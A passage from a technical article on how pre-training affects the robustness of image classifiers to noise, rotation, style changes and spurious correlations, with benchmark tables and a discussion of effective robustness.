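| Rotated 50° | 68.1 | 55.4 | 68.4 | 58.0 |
| Rotated 70° | 44.5 | 40.5 | 46.7 | 37.6 |
| Rotated 90° | 36.5 | 37.9 | 39.8 | 32.1 |

The networks trained from scratch did about as well as the pre-trained ones on clean digits but far better on noisy ones. At the mildest noise level, the ResNet-50 trained from scratch was more than 40 points ahead of CLIP, so it must still have scored around 95% or higher. On rotated digits, the networks trained from scratch were slightly ahead at mild and moderate angles, but the pre-trained networks were much better at large angles. The best starting point therefore depends on both the kind of shift and its severity.

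Li and colleagues suggest that the pre-trained networks were so sensitive to this type of noise because it is very rare in ImageNet and in CLIP's training data. But the networks trained from scratch had never seen noise either. A fuller explanation might be that features learned from photographs respond to fine texture, which noise disturbs, while training on digits favours larger strokes. Full fine-tuning might have removed much of this weakness because, unlike linear probing, it can change the features.

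Adding digits with level 1 noise to the training data raised accuracy at level 2 from 24.8% to 90.2% for the ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and from 35.9% to 86.3% for CLIP. At level 4, CLIP was more accurate, at 41.2% compared with 33.1% for the ImageNet network. Among 20 ResNet-50s trained from scratch on the same two noise levels, the three that did best at level 4 averaged 97.4%. The researchers chose these three for their level 4 accuracy, which inflates the average somewhat but explains little of the gap between them and the pre-trained networks.

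The task matters as well as the shift. CLIP handled noise better than the ImageNet networks did on digits, but worse on photographs of 15 bird species. With vision transformers, the ImageNet network's lead on the birds grew from 4 points on clean photographs to 34 at the strongest noise. These species are ImageNet classes, so the ImageNet network had already learned to recognise them. The clean test photographs also came from ImageNet's training set, which probably inflates that network's score on them.

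The paper also reports that the ImageNet network's lead grew as the researchers lowered the resolution of the bird photographs. For the vision transformers, though, the lead first shrank from 4 points to almost nothing at around 84 pixels across, then grew to about 8 points at 34 pixels.

### Why one severity level cannot stand for a range

A test at a single severity can give the wrong impression of a network. On digits rotated by 10 degrees, the two vision transformers look equally good, but at 50 degrees the ImageNet network is 10 points ahead of CLIP. The problem also affects comparisons of training methods. Li and colleagues trained small networks from scratch with two methods designed to improve generalisation, CAD and Mixup. At noise level 4, the best CAD networks scored 94.1% and the best Mixup networks 93.2%. Two levels higher, the same CAD networks scored 58.6% and the same Mixup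 networks 69.2%.

Training on severely shifted images does not always improve accuracy under milder shifts. Training on clean and very noisy digits generally helped at all noise levels in between. But adding strongly rotated digits could reduce accuracy at the mildest angles, and adding very dark photographs to CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy even on the original photographs.

Similar reversals occur with more realistic images. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add snow, fog, painting style and 11 other changes to pictures of ImageNet classes at increasing strengths, and tested more than 40 classifiers on the results. With the painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other designs at low strength but worse at high strength. With the cartoon style, the order did not change with strength.

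The benchmark also records each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which a network gets the image wrong. Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, but many appeared suddenly at one strength of the cartoon style, perhaps because networks began to predict the ImageNet class "comic book". To study inheritance, one could use failure points to check whether networks with the same pre-training fail on the same images at the same strength.

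To compare kinds of pre-training, Dünkel and colleagues scored each network by adding up how much its error rose at every strength and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Lower scores are better. The scores below are for vision transformers of the same size.

| Training before the final ImageNet training | Relative error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.926 |
| Larger ImageNet, with labels | 0.722 |
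| ImageNet without labels, MAE | 0.732 |
| ImageNet without labels, MoCo v3 | 0.669 |
| ImageNet without labels, DINO | 0.636 |

Pre-training improved robustness even when it used no additional images. The paper concludes that pre-training without labels helps more than a larger labelled dataset, but this holds for only two of the three methods without labels. A transformer with a more modern training recipe (DeiT3) and no separate pre-training scored 0.610, better than any network in the table. The benefit of pre-training therefore depends on how well the comparison network was trained from scratch. The researchers also warn that, because the images are artificial, some failures may come from the image generator rather than the intended change.

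An image change that looks worse to a person is not necessarily harder for a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that one type of blur reduced the accuracy of nine vision-language models most at its mildest setting and least at its strongest, though these models answer questions about images and are not fine-tuned classifiers.

### Testing the rule against broader evidence

The results for noisy digits are consistent with the claim that pre-training helps only with new kinds of input, but they show that it does not always help with such inputs. As in the two-weight example, what a network keeps from pre-training can be useful or harmful on them. It was useful for rotation and harmful for noise.

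Only results on in-support shifts could contradict the rule, and Wiles and colleagues seem to report some. They compared 19 methods by training more than 85,000 networks on six datasets. In the training data, an attribute was spuriously correlated with the label, some of its values were rare (low-data drift), or some were missing (unseen data shift). Only unseen data shift is clearly out-of-support, yet ImageNet pre-training consistently improved accuracy under spurious correlations and was consistently the best method under low-data drift.

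These are gains in accuracy, but the rule is about effective robustness. A pre-trained network can gain accuracy on shifted images just by moving further along the usual line. The training sets also included a varying number of images that broke the spurious correlation. When there were very few, the shift was close to out-of-support, as with the 90% tint.

Wiles and colleagues found that pre-training also gave no consistent benefit on some out-of-support shifts, including tissue slides from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. This seems to conflict with Miller and colleagues' finding that ImageNet pre-training gave effective robustness on wildlife photographs, but the two studies used different measures and training procedures.

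Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) found more consistent gains in a larger follow-up, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They trained over 100,000 networks and included combinations of the three shifts. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The researchers set the shifts themselves in the controlled collections, while the real collections contain wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides.

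| Network | Controlled, scratch | Controlled, pre-trained | Real, scratch | Real, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 57.0 | 80.0 | 47.0 | 67.5 |
| Vision transformer | 49.6 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 70.9 |

Pre-training improved accuracy for every method and kind of shift, including spurious correlations. But these results again measure only accuracy, and 1% of the images in each spurious-correlation training set did not follow the correlation. Without pre-training, larger ResNets were less accurate, which suggests that they had too little data. Some of the benefit of pre-training is therefore probably a general improvement in accuracy.

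In the same study, most of the fine-tuned networks did worse than zero-shot models when the controlled fine-tuning data contained a spurious correlation, even with pre-training, but most did better when the data only had rare or missing attribute values. This result supports the rule more directly, since it is what one would expect if fine-tuning on biased data introduces errors that pre-training cannot prevent.

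*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) also found that pre-training had a limited effect on a biased dataset. In a preliminary test, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CelebA did better than one trained from scratch. But its effective robustness was still well below that of a generative classifier, which learns what images of each class look like and chooses the class that best explains a new image. The generative classifier had no pre-training, so changing the training objective helped more than pre-training on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

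The clearest exception to the rule is a harmful one. The gender bias in the networks that predicted age remained after full fine-tuning on balanced data, so the starting weights can also affect familiar kinds of input.

Neither large comparison shows how often this happens, because both report only accuracy. One could repeat their spurious-correlation tests with different numbers of exceptions to the correlation, measure effective robustness each time, and track errors on individual images across several training runs. If the rule is right, then as exceptions become more common, pre-training should add less effective robustness, and fewer errors should recur only in networks with the same pre-trained weights.
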